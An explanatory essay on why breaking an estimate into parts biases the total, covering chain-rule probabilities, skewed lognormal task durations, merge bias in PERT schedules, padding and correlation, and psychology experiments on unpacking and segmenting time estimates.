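# How Breaking an Estimate into Parts Biases the Total

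## Estimating a whole from its parts: sums, products and alternatives

Decomposition is the practice of dividing a question into parts, estimating each part, and combining the results into an answer. Builders price houses this way, and forecasters use it for events with no track record, such as the arrival of a new technology by a certain year. A *decomposed estimate* is a total computed from separate estimates of its parts, while a *whole estimate* is a direct judgement of the total. Software planners call these bottom-up and top-down estimates. Jørgensen's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* defines top-down estimation as judging the effort of the project as a whole, and bottom-up estimation as adding up the effort of its activities, sometimes with an allowance for unexpected work.

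The two methods often give different totals. Suppose someone plans to repaint a bedroom. The last room took most of a weekend, so they estimate 14 hours for the whole job. Then they list the tasks, which add up to 10 hours: one to move the furniture, two to fill and sand the walls, one to put up masking tape, five to apply two coats of paint and one to clean up.

Or suppose you want to estimate the chance that a friend's café will open by 1 June. You might say 50% if you judge it as a whole. You could also estimate each step separately. The landlord has to sign the lease (80%), the council has to grant a licence (70%, if the lease is signed), and the builders have to finish on time (60%, if the other two happen). Multiplying these gives about 34%.

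Neither gap shows which estimate is wrong. The last bedroom may have been in terrible condition, or the friend's enthusiasm may have inflated the 50%. The painter will find out on Sunday evening. The café's outcome will be less informative, since opening on time is compatible with both 34% and 50%, and judging probability estimates requires comparing many of them with what happened.

### The three operations

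The bedroom estimate is a sum. If the parts are X₁ to Xₙ, the total is

T = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ

and here 1 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 10 hours. If the job really takes 14 hours, the *relative error*, meaning the gap between estimate and actual value divided by the actual value, is 4/14, or 29%.

The café estimate is a product, and it needs *conditional probability*: the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The usual notation is P(B | A), "the probability of B given A", and its definition is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging that definition, and repeating the step for each further event, gives the *chain rule*:

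P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

For the café, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. Each factor is the chance that one thing goes well, given that everything before it has. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Independence + Chain Rule* (2026) illustrate the rule with a shuffled deck. The chance that the top three cards are one particular king, one particular jack and one particular five, in that order, is 1/52 × 1/51 × 1/50. The denominators shrink because each card dealt leaves one fewer in the deck.

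Two events are *independent* if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other, so that P(B | A) equals P(B). Only then can an estimator ignore the conditions and multiply the plain probabilities. It's easy to assume independence where there is none, as an example from the same slides shows. One coin is fair and a second lands heads 85% of the time. A die roll decides which coin to flip, and that coin is flipped twice. Someone who doesn't know the result of the roll should give each flip a 67.5% chance of heads. Multiplying 0.675 by itself gives 0.456 for two heads, but the correct answer is 0.486. A first head makes it more likely that the biased coin was chosen, which raises the chance of a second head to about 72%.

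The flips are dependent only because the observer doesn't know which coin it is. The first flip doesn't physically affect the second, and the flips become independent once someone reveals the coin. The mistake is small for two flips but grows with more of them. For ten heads in ten flips, the naive product is 2.0% and the correct probability is 9.9%, about five times as high. The same may well be true of the café, because a landlord who signs promptly is some evidence that the friend is organised, and organised people are more likely to get their licences.

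The third operation deals with *alternative routes*, which are different ways of reaching the same outcome, any one of which is enough. If the routes are independent, the easiest method is to compute the chance that all of them fail and subtract it from one:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))

The slides apply this to three factory sensors that raise an alarm with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The chance that all three go off is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.79. So the same three probabilities give 6% or 79%, depending on whether the outcome requires all three alarms or just one. If the sensors tended to go off together, the 79% would fall, but never below 50%, the chance that the most sensitive sensor goes off.

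When the routes exclude each other, their probabilities add. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the landlord refuses, in which case the friend can rent a second shop and has a 30% chance of opening there by June. That route contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which raises the café's total from about 34% to about 40%. The original chain gave the correct probability of opening *in the first shop*.

### Mean, median and most likely value

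"Ten hours" is a single number that represents a range of possibilities, and there is more than one way to choose it. The *mean* is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. The *median* is the value that the quantity is equally likely to exceed or fall below. The *most likely value* is the one with the highest probability. An exercise in UC San Diego's *Simple summary statistics* uses the numbers −20, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Their median is 20 and their mean is 32, because the size of the largest number, 100, raises the mean without affecting the median.

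For a symmetrical quantity, all of these are the same. Costs and durations are often lopsided, though. A job that normally takes five hours can't take less than zero, but it can take thirty.

This matters for sums because means add and the other two generally don't. The mean of a total is always the sum of the means of its parts, however the parts are related, as the course notes *Expected Values of Linear Combinations of Random Variables* emphasise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for the US Congress, has a worked example of what goes wrong when most likely values are added. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* considers a purchase of 32 unmanned aircraft and splits the cost of each aircraft into seven elements, with a minimum, a most likely and a maximum figure for each element. The most likely figures sum to $77 million per aircraft, or $2.47 billion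 for all 32.

GAO's guide then describes a simulation that draws a cost for every element from its range, adds up the costs, and repeats this thousands of times. The median total is $2.61 billion. The sum of each element's most likely cost is $2.47 billion, which has roughly an 85% chance of being too low.

Software causes most of the underestimate. Its most likely cost is $35.5 million per aircraft, with a minimum of $32.3 million and a maximum of $52.5 million, so it could exceed the most likely figure by much more than it could fall below it. If each cost follows a triangular distribution (a common choice, which rises in a straight line from the minimum to the most likely value and falls in a straight line to the maximum), its mean is the average of the three figures, which is $40.1 million for software. Adding the means of all seven elements gives about $2.63 billion, close to the simulated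 median. Software accounts for almost nine tenths of the difference between that total and $2.47 billion.

### How spread adds up

*Correlation* measures how far two quantities move together. It runs from −1 to 1, and independent quantities have a correlation of zero. Correlation doesn't affect the mean of a sum, but it has a large effect on the spread. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical deviation. For two quantities,

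Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov, is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The course notes set an exercise with scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Maths scores have a mean of 527 and a standard deviation of 107, and reading scores have a mean of 533 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean total is 1,060 whatever the correlation. The standard deviation of the total is about 146 if the scores are uncorrelated, 195 if the correlation is 0.77, and 71 if it is −0.77.

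*Properties of Expectations/Variances of Sums of RVs* points out that two independent dice total 12 only once in 36 rolls, because both have to land on six. If the dice were positively correlated, they would more often both land high or both land low. In the extreme case, where the second die always copies the first, they would total 12 once in six rolls.

### Random error and bias

The same mathematics applies to an estimator's mistakes. A *random error* is as likely to be too high as too low, while a *bias* is a tendency to err in one direction. GAO's *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* separates estimating error from estimating bias. It divides bias into cognitive bias, which it attributes to inexperience, and motivational bias, where managers deliberately lower a figure to make a programme more attractive to its backers.

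Consider a project of ten tasks that will each take ten hours. First suppose each estimate is off by about three hours, in a random direction and independently of the others. Some errors cancel, so the typical error in the total is 3 × √10, or about 9.5 hours. This is under 10% of the project, even though each estimate is off by about 30%. Splitting the work into a hundred one-hour tasks, with each estimate again off by about 30%, would reduce the typical error in the total to about three hours.

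Splitting work into more tasks doesn't reduce a bias that every estimate shares. If every estimate is 20% too low, the total for a 100-hour job will be 80 hours, even if the planner splits it into a hundred tasks.

In an intermediate case, the errors are random but correlated. The planner might have misjudged the skill of the one person doing all ten tasks. Then every estimate is off by three hours in the same direction, and the total is off by 30 hours. Such mistakes could average out to zero over many projects, but within a single project they have the same effect as a bias.

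A 20% bias in every part of a sum produces a 20% bias in the total, but in a product, the same percentage error in every step compounds. The table shows the effect when each step has a true probability of 90% and the estimator answers 81%, a tenth too low.

| Number of steps | True probability | Estimated probability | Estimate as a share of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 53% | 73% |
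| 5 | 59% | 35% | 59% |
| 10 | 35% | 12% | 35% |

When ten steps are multiplied together, errors that hardly anyone would notice in a single step compound. If each step is 10% too low, the result is about a third of its proper value, and if each is 10% too high, the result is 2.6 times its proper value.

Random errors still partly cancel in a product. A 2021 blog post, *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates*, explains that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so errors in those logarithms combine like errors in any other sum. If ten factors have independent errors of about 10% each, up or down at random, the product is typically wrong by a factor of around 1.35.

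This cancellation is the main argument for decomposing an estimate. Fermi estimates, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, are rough figures that people reach by multiplying guesses. In *Introduction to Fermi estimates*, Sempere (2022) claims only that multiplying the steps sometimes gives a more accurate answer than estimating the quantity directly. The blog post proposes a test for when to split an estimate. The estimator gives a low and a high guess for the whole and for each factor, then squares the logarithm of each range's high-to-low ratio. Splitting is worthwhile if the squares for the factors add up to less than the square for the whole.

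Its example is the population of Chile, which is about 18 million. The direct guess was a range from one million to 100 million, with a midpoint of 10 million on a logarithmic scale. The split version multiplied the number of regions (between 5 and 30) by the people per region (between half a million and five million), which gave 19 million. The squared widths of the ranges, measured in powers of ten, add up to 1.6 for the two factors, compared with 4 for the whole, so the test favours splitting. Part of the split guess's accuracy was luck, because the guess for the number of regions was too low (12 against 16) and the guess for people per region was too high, so the errors offset each other. A single success picked by the person explaining the method isn't much evidence that it works. But the condition behind it is sound, and Jørgensen states the same one for software, that adding up tasks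 makes sense only if people can estimate the tasks more accurately than the whole.

### Where a bias can come from

These formulas are all theorems, so the answer is right if the list of parts is complete, the numbers are right and the formula fits the problem. If decomposed estimates are consistently too high or too low, the bias must come from the list of parts, the numbers people give to them, or the way people combine those numbers.

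The examples include some possible mistakes. The painter's list omits a trip to the shop for more paint, and the café's first chain omitted a second shop. An estimator who is uneasy about going above 80% will give too low a probability to every near-certain step. Someone who adds the most likely costs and then treats the sum as equally likely to be too high or too low is combining the parts wrongly. The algebra can't show how often people make these mistakes, or whether the errors raise or lower estimates on balance.

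The *multiple-stage fallacy*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying, makes chains of events look too improbable. Psychologists have named two tendencies that don't obviously bias estimates in the same direction. The *planning fallacy* is underestimating how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks took longer. The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events in it, such as thinking the café is more likely to open by June *and* be full every weekend than to open by June. The combination can't be more probable, because whenever both events happen, the café has opened by June. This fallacy makes chains of events look too probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, trace it to representativeness, because the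 combination can fit people's picture of the situation better than one of its components does.

Either kind of estimate can be checked against a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases whose results help predict a new one. For the bedroom, the reference class is the rooms the same person has painted before. The 14-hour estimate used only one past case.

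## Why a sum of parts can come out too low

The painter in the bedroom example left a trip to the shop off the list. An unlisted task counts as zero, so the total falls short by the time it takes. People also list tasks that turn out to be unnecessary, but a missing task is much harder to notice because it isn't in the plan for readers to question.

### Missing parts

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they first published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students had to divide 100 delayed trips among the branches.

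Two other groups saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. If they had allowed for the missing branches, their figure for "all other problems" would have grown by the total the first group gave those branches. The researchers later repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other problems" in the full tree | What it should have become | What it became |
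|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches people could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% among students whose tree had no starting, ignition or mischief branch.

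Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems to understate the difference a little, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students with the same tree moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were small (13 saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one), but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

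The answers had to add up to 100, so this experiment shows how people divide a total, not how large they think the total is. A second study by the same researchers is closer to planning. In that study, people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start *for any reason* than people who saw the full tree did. Neither study asked about time, but the experiments on unpacking did.

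Work that doesn't belong to any one part is especially easy to miss. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. An engineer could check the hold and the controls separately and never think of this. In a project, the equivalent is the work of fitting the parts together. GAO's costing example for unmanned aircraft has a separate line for integration, assembly and testing, with a most likely cost of $2.1 million per aircraft. Forgetting that line would have lowered the estimate for all 32 aircraft by $68 million.

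Planners also often leave out repeated work. In *Research Notes for Chapter 16*, which accompany their scheduling textbook, Baker and Trietsch (2019) point out that standard project diagrams can't contain loops, although later events may force a team to redo earlier work. If a component has a 30% chance of failing each test and must be rebuilt after every failure, the team will build it an average of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, times. A planner who lists the task once has left out 30% of the average work.

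A total can also come out too low because it omits tasks that probably won't be needed. If a ten-day repair has a 20% chance of being necessary, its mean duration is two days, but its most likely and median durations are both zero, so leaving it out seems reasonable. With ten such repairs, all independent, the chance of needing at least one is 89%, and the average amount of extra work is 20 days. Leaving them all out makes the total too low, even though the planner considered each repair and correctly judged it unlikely.

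### Adding the wrong number for each part

The same thing happens, less visibly, with tasks that are certain to be needed. For example, a project might have ten independent tasks, done one after another. Each task's duration follows a *lognormal* distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. The median duration is 10 days, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, σ, is 0.8. Such a task takes between 4.5 and 22 days about two thirds of the time, and more than 37 days one time in twenty.

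For a lognormal quantity with median m, the other two averages are

most likely value = m × e^(−σ²) = 10 × e^(−0.64) ≈ 5.3 days

mean = m × e^(σ²/2) = 10 × e^(0.32) ≈ 13.8 days

For each figure, the table compares the sum over the ten tasks with the value for the whole project. The 90th percentile is the duration that a task or the project has a 90% chance of not exceeding.

| Figure | One task (days) | Sum over ten tasks | Actual figure for the total |
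|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 5.3 | 53 | about 120 |
| Median | 10 | 100 | about 132 |
| Mean | 13.8 | 138 | 138 |
| 90th percentile | 27.9 | 279 | about 192 |

A sum of lognormal quantities isn't itself lognormal, so the median of the total has no simple formula, but a standard approximation works well. Each task has a variance of about 170, and because the tasks are independent, the total has a variance of about 1,700. A lognormal distribution with that variance and a mean of 137.7 has a median of

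137.7 / √(1 + 1,700/137.7²) ≈ 132 days

Even if all the task estimates are accurate medians, the project has only about a one in six chance of finishing within their 100-day total. If the planner adds the most likely task durations instead, the total is 53 days, and the project has almost no chance of finishing in that time.

The sum comes out too low because these durations are lopsided. Each task has only a 10% chance of taking more than 28 days, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 65%, and that chance rises with the number of tasks. The median total is about 15% above the sum of the medians with two such tasks, 32% above with ten, and 37% above with a hundred, which is almost the full difference between a single task's mean and median.

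When tasks are not equally uncertain, one of them can account for most of the underestimate. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) gives an example of three tasks that each have a median of one week, with σ equal to 0.5, 1 and 2. The total has a median of four weeks and a mean of 10.2 weeks, and the most uncertain task contributes 7.4 weeks of that mean. Someone with limited time to improve this plan should spend nearly all of it on that task.

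Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012) tested the lognormal distribution on field data from several sources and recommended it for task times. Vazquez, Marasinou and colleagues (2023), in *Activity delay patterns in project networks*, studied 180 construction schedules and found that delays were lognormal after correcting for known risk factors. Their finding is consistent with the recommendation, though it concerns delays rather than whole durations.

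Bernhardsson also looked at a set of software estimates he found online. The median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, and the mean ratio was 1.81. A lognormal distribution with that gap between mean and median would have σ of about 1.1, so the 0.8 in the example isn't extreme. He notes that this is only one dataset, that he doubts it is representative, and that he left the smallest tasks out of his analysis of the distribution. When he fitted a distribution with heavier tails than the lognormal, the mean overrun was infinite. No project takes infinitely long, but this result suggests that an average taken from past projects may depend heavily on whether the records include an extreme overrun.

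This would be harmless if people gave means when asked for an estimate. In *The world is skewed*, Jørgensen reports a survey in which software professionals estimated the work for four systems and then chose the description closest to what they had in mind. The list of descriptions didn't include the mean. The most common answer, at 37%, was the effort needed if they met no serious problems. Another 27% had estimated the most likely effort, 5% the median, and 9% an amount they were unlikely to exceed. The remaining 22% didn't know or had meant something else.

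When people combine estimates of the parts, they mostly don't seem to add anything to compensate. In two studies from Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's *When 2 + 2 should be 5* (2022), professionals with estimating experience gave totals that were inconsistent with their own estimates of the individual tasks. A third study traced the inconsistency to people adding uncertain quantities as if they were ordinary numbers, which Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen call the summation fallacy.

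### Tasks that run side by side

So far the tasks have followed one another, so the amount of work and the time to finish it have been the same. When several people work at the same time, the hours of labour still add up, but the finishing date depends on whoever finishes last.

Suppose five teams work independently, and each has an even chance of finishing by 1 June. The chance that all five do is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For an even chance that all five finish by then, each team would need an 87% chance of finishing its own part. If the five tasks are like those in the lognormal example, with a median of 10 days each, the median time until all of them are done is about 25 days. A planner who allows 10 days for this stage has therefore underestimated it, even though 10 days is the correct median for each task.

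GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a building that needs an electrical test and a plumbing test, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both finish on time is 36%, and adding a heating test that also has a 60% chance lowers it to 22%. The resulting underestimate is called *merge bias* because it arises wherever parallel paths in a schedule merge.

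Real schedules can have far more than three paths. In February 2011, the schedule for a US Coast Guard cutter had 57 tasks leading directly into one milestone, the ship's preliminary delivery, which was already five days late. GAO found that the programme's review two months earlier had identified a single risk. If each of the 57 tasks had a 95% chance of being on time, independently of the others, the milestone would have had about a 5% chance of being on time. The tasks surely weren't independent, since the same shipyard was building the whole vessel, so the true chance was probably higher.

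Engineers have known about the problem since the beginning of modern project planning. In the late 1950s the US Navy developed the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) to manage the Polaris missile project. A PERT planner draws a network showing which tasks have to wait for which others, and gives each task a minimum, a most likely and a maximum duration. The usual formula then estimates the mean:

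mean ≈ (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6

This partly corrects the skew. A task with figures of 45, 50 and 150 hours gets a mean of about 66 hours instead of 50. The planner then adds the means along each path through the network and takes the total for the longest path, called the *critical path*, as the project's expected duration.

The last step is the one that goes wrong. Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, recounts how Fulkerson, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, showed that it always gives an optimistic answer. If Y₁ to Yₖ are the lengths of the paths, the project takes as long as the longest of them, and

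E[max(Y₁, …, Yₖ)] ≥ max(E[Y₁], …, E[Yₖ])

where E means the average. The proof takes only a few lines. Pick the path with the largest average length. The project can never finish before that path does, so the project's average duration is at least as large. The two sides are equal only if the same path is certain to be the longest every time. In any other case, some other path sometimes holds up the project, and the PERT calculation has no allowance for it.

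Möhring illustrates the error with parallel jobs that each take between zero and two months, with every duration equally likely. Each job takes one month on average, so PERT gives a total of one month however many jobs there are. With eight jobs, finishing them all takes 1.8 months on average, and the chance of finishing within one month is 1 in 256. Increasing the number of jobs or their variance can make the error as large as you like.

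Fulkerson's *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks* (1962) offered a better approximation that is never worse than the PERT figure. MacCrimmon and Ryavec's *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964) analysed errors in both the single task estimates and the network calculation. Klingel's *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* (1966) discussed an actual project where the bias was very large. The bias is greatest when several parallel paths have similar average lengths and large variances. A manager may then think the project is very likely to finish on time when its chances are very poor.

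None of this seems to have changed practice much. In *Why Projects Are "Always" Late*, Schonberger (1981) complained that working project managers generally still didn't use the idea in their decisions. The original PERT team is only partly to blame. Baker and Trietsch note that the team's 1959 paper described the critical-path shortcut as an approximation. The team was in a hurry, and other people made its shortcuts standard.

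Baker and Trietsch also criticize researchers for spending decades on merge bias while neglecting the task estimates that go into the network. A more exact treatment of parallel paths doesn't help much if the estimate for every task on them is 30% too low. Practitioners had told the PERT team that they didn't trust experts to give unbiased task estimates. The team recommended checking estimates against results and correcting them, but Baker and Trietsch know of nobody who followed this advice.

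### When the sum is too high

Planners who have underestimated before often add a safety margin to every task. In the ten-task example, a cautious planner might give each task its 90th percentile, 27.9 days, for a total of 279 days. But the whole project has a 90% chance of finishing within 192 days. It has only about a 1% chance of needing more than 279 days, because that would require delays in many independent tasks or an enormous delay in one.

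The planner needs to allow only about 19 days per task, roughly each task's 79th percentile, to have a 90% chance of finishing the whole project on time. The margins can be smaller because tasks that finish early offset some of the ones that finish late.

In this example, the tasks' 70th percentiles add up to roughly the 70th percentile of the total. Adding a lower percentile of each task gives too low a figure for the same percentile of the total, and adding a higher one gives too high a figure. Adding all the minimums and all the maximums therefore gives a range that is too wide. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that people who add in this way do produce intervals that are far too wide.

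Padding each part inflates the total less when one part accounts for most of the uncertainty. In GAO's aircraft example, the simulated total has an 80% chance of staying within $2.79 billion. If each cost follows a triangular distribution, the 80th percentiles of the seven elements add up to about $2.83 billion. The gap is small because almost all the uncertainty is in the software, and the other elements vary too little to offset much of it.

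These calculations also assume that the planner knows where the 90th percentile is, but people's margins are usually too small. Slovic and colleagues report experiments in which people gave ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value, and 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside. If the planner's 90th percentiles are really 70th percentiles, they add up to about 152 days, well short of the 192 days the plan needs. Padding can also make up for tasks missing from the list, although only by luck. So a padded total may be too high or too low, and it's hard to know which without records of how earlier estimates turned out.

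A second problem with padding is that people may use up the extra time. In their data, Trietsch and colleagues had to allow for this *Parkinson effect*, named after the saying that work expands to fill the time available. Because of it, early finishes often don't show up. If each of the ten tasks in the example has a deadline of 10 days and nobody ever hands work over early, the average total rises from 138 days to about 159, because the long tasks still run late and the short ones no longer compensate. If each deadline were 27.9 days instead, the project could never take less than 279 days, so the excessive estimate would look accurate.

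A sum can also come out too high when the planner adds the durations of steps that happen at the same time. Five of the lognormal tasks have medians that add up to 50 days. If five teams do them in parallel, the median time to finish all five is the 25 days calculated above. Adding the five medians gives twice that time, and using just one of them gives less than half of it.

### What correlation changes

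Treating the ten tasks as independent simplifies the arithmetic but is not very realistic. At the opposite extreme, the tasks are perfectly correlated, so they all reach the same percentile together, and the project is equivalent to a single task multiplied by ten. Adding the tasks' medians or 90th percentiles then gives the correct figure for the project, which is 100 days for the median and 279 days for the 90th percentile.

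Perfect correlation also makes the range of likely totals much wider. With independent tasks, there is an 80% chance that the total falls between roughly 90 and 192 days. With perfect correlation, that range is 36 to 279 days, because short tasks no longer offset long ones. The mean is still 138 days, so a company that runs many such projects and budgets 100 days for each will overrun by the same average amount as it would with independent tasks. Half of its projects will now finish within budget, but the others will overrun by more.

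Perfect correlation also removes merge bias when the parallel tasks have the same distribution. If the five teams each have an even chance of finishing by 1 June and always succeed or fail together, the chance that they all finish by then is 50% rather than 3%.

Trietsch and colleagues confirmed that task durations in real projects depend on each other, and modelled this with a common factor that multiplies every task's duration. For example, an inexperienced crew might take 20% longer on every task, which makes the whole project take 20% longer whether its tasks run in sequence or in parallel. If such a factor accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of each task's duration, the ten-task project has a median of about 115 days and a 90th percentile of about 248. Adding the tasks' medians still gives a total that is too low, and adding their 90th percentiles gives one that is too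 high, but both errors are less than half as large as with independent tasks.

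## How listing the parts lengthens people's time estimates

People who list the tasks in a job usually give a longer time estimate than people who judge the whole job at once. The list usually leaves something out, which makes the total too low, but a quick judgement of the whole can leave out even more. If a bedroom takes 14 hours to paint, someone who thinks mainly of applying the paint might say 8 hours. Listing the tasks might raise that to 10, which is still 4 hours short.

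The painter's estimate in the earlier example fell from 14 hours for the whole job to 10 for the listed parts, but the 14 hours came from experience with the last room. In most experiments on listing, people had no record of a similar job to consult and had to imagine the work.

Psychologists have tested two procedures. *Unpacking* means naming the components and then making a single estimate of the whole. *Segmentation* means estimating each component separately and adding up the answers to get a decomposed estimate.

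### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *support theory* (1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) gives the example of "death due to disease". People think of a few typical diseases, such as cancer, and judge how strongly the evidence supports those. A description that also names diabetes and influenza may remind them of causes they would otherwise have neglected.

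If s(A) is the support for description A, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Now suppose that A₁ and A₂ exclude each other and together make up A. The theory's *subadditivity* claim is

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The first inequality describes unpacking, in which naming the parts raises support or leaves it unchanged. The second describes segmentation, in which judging the parts separately can raise the total further. In the 1994 version, the second was an equality. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky changed it to an inequality in 1997 because people who read "A₁ or A₂" may merge the two back into A. If people followed the rules of probability, both would be equalities.

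Students who judged why a car won't start showed a similar effect. Those who saw a tree of possible causes with separate branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief gave these and "all other problems" a combined 46.8%. Those whose tree left the three causes unnamed under "all other problems" gave that branch only 14.0%.

For durations, the equivalent claim is that people's estimate for a whole task is shortest, their estimate after naming its parts is longer, and the sum of their separate estimates for each part is longest. This ordering compares the estimates only with each other. More detail should lengthen estimates, but whether it makes them more accurate depends on how much, if at all, the shorter ones underestimated the actual duration.

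### Adding up separate estimates

In *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, Forsyth and Burt (2006) tested segmentation by giving 40 students six short office tasks. Half the students estimated three tasks separately (proofreading three pages, delivering eight letters and phoning for a report on river conditions) and gave a single estimate for the other three together (balancing an account, buying a candy bar and putting 20 job applications in alphabetical order). The other half did the reverse. Everyone then did the tasks while a researcher discreetly timed them. A second experiment, with 40 different students, used tasks that took roughly 20 to 35 minutes each.

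All times in the table are averages in minutes. Different students gave the separate and single estimates for each set of tasks, so each estimate has its own actual time.

| Tasks | Sum of separate estimates | Actual time | Single estimate | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: proofreading, letters, river report | 24.1 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 14.5 |
| Short: account, candy bar, sorting | 22.1 | 12.1 | 17.9 | 12.8 |
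| Long: proofreading, written report, phone book search | 77.3 | 77.5 | 59.6 | 85.5 |
| Long: accounts, sorting, library search | 84.7 | 76.6 | 59.0 | 71.6 |

The sum was between 23% and 50% higher than the single estimate in every row, although the difference in the second row wasn't statistically significant. For the short tasks, this made the estimates worse. The sums were 60% and 83% too high, while the single estimates were 11% and 40% too high. For the long tasks, the sums were much better. One was almost exactly right and the other 11% too high, while the single estimates were 30% and 18% too low. (The paper's abstract reports that grouping the tasks improved accuracy in both experiments, but its own figures show the opposite for the long ones.)

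Forgotten tasks can't explain these gaps, because the students who gave a single estimate had the three tasks written in front of them, just like the students who estimated each task separately. Those who gave a single estimate may have overlooked some of the work within each task, but there could also be another cause.

Rounding probably isn't the main reason separate estimates add up to more than a single estimate for the whole. It can lengthen the total, because someone who rounds a three-minute task up to five minutes adds two minutes, and doing this for three tasks adds six. In the first experiment, 73% of the estimates were round figures such as multiples of five minutes. But when the same researchers later had people mark a point on a time line instead of writing a number, the separate estimates still added up to more.

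The result is also the opposite of what one would expect from skewed task durations. If people gave the median time for each task and for the whole set, their estimate for the set should usually be higher than the sum of their estimates for the tasks.

The estimates for the parts don't always add up to more than the estimate for the whole, though. Forsyth and Burt also cite a 1997 experiment by Byram on assembling a computer stand. The median estimate was 60 minutes for the whole stand, and 25, 15 and 15 minutes for its three parts, which add up to 55. The job took 70.5 minutes on average, so splitting the estimate didn't make it more accurate.

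### Naming the parts before judging the whole

*If you don't want to be late, enumerate* (2004), by Justin Kruger and Matt Evans, applied support theory to time estimates in five experiments. In one, people predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed the people they planned to buy for gave longer predictions. Other tasks included formatting a document and getting ready for a date. NYU Stern's *Prof. Justin Kruger's research on punctuality is cited* also mentions preparing a meal.

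Unpacking also made the predictions less biased. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues point out in *Bigger Not Better* (2015) that this result is limited because the predictions had always been too low before unpacking. Anything that lengthened them, including a rule to add a fifth to every answer, would have moved them in the right direction.

Results are mixed. Roy, Burns and Radzevick (2019), in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, list six papers in which unpacking generally lengthened estimates, including the one by Kruger and Evans, and two in which it had no effect. This count is open to dispute, because they credit a 1997 study by Connolly and Dean with a helpful effect, while Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, cite the same study as one where breaking up the task didn't work.

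Time estimates seem to depend heavily on which parts people are reminded of. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 Italian students how long they would need to format the same dictionary entry to match a printed version. Students who got no reminder estimated 8.5 minutes on average. Those whose instructions mentioned special phonetic characters estimated 12.7 minutes, and those whose instructions mentioned italics and bold type estimated 6.2. The last result contradicts support theory, under which naming a part should never shorten the estimate.

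The researchers suggest that naming parts narrows people's attention to those parts. Naming typical parts, which people would have thought of anyway, barely changes the estimate. But when the parts are atypical, people judge the whole task by them. An earlier study of probability judgements had found the same pattern. People thought "death due to disease" less likely when the description named pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis.

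Where a part falls in the sequence can matter too. In a second experiment, 101 students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date after going jogging. The average was 58 minutes with no reminder, 74 minutes with a reminder about taking off their jogging clothes, and 49 minutes with a reminder about putting on the clothes they had chosen. (These averages give men and women equal weight.) Only the difference between the two reminders was statistically significant. Undressing takes about four minutes, so it can't account for the 16-minute gap between the group reminded of it and the group with no reminder. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people imagine the steps after the one they are reminded of more thoroughly than the steps before it, and nearly every step in getting ready comes after undressing.

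The evidence that typical parts have no effect is weaker. In a third experiment, with 125 students, the reminders were about showering and getting dressed, and the differences weren't significant. But the average estimates were 49 minutes with no reminder and 65 with the early one, a gap almost as large as in the previous experiment. The responses varied so much that the result is compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one.

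These three experiments compared estimates with each other but didn't measure how long the tasks took, so they can't show whether 6 or 13 minutes was the more accurate estimate for the dictionary entry.

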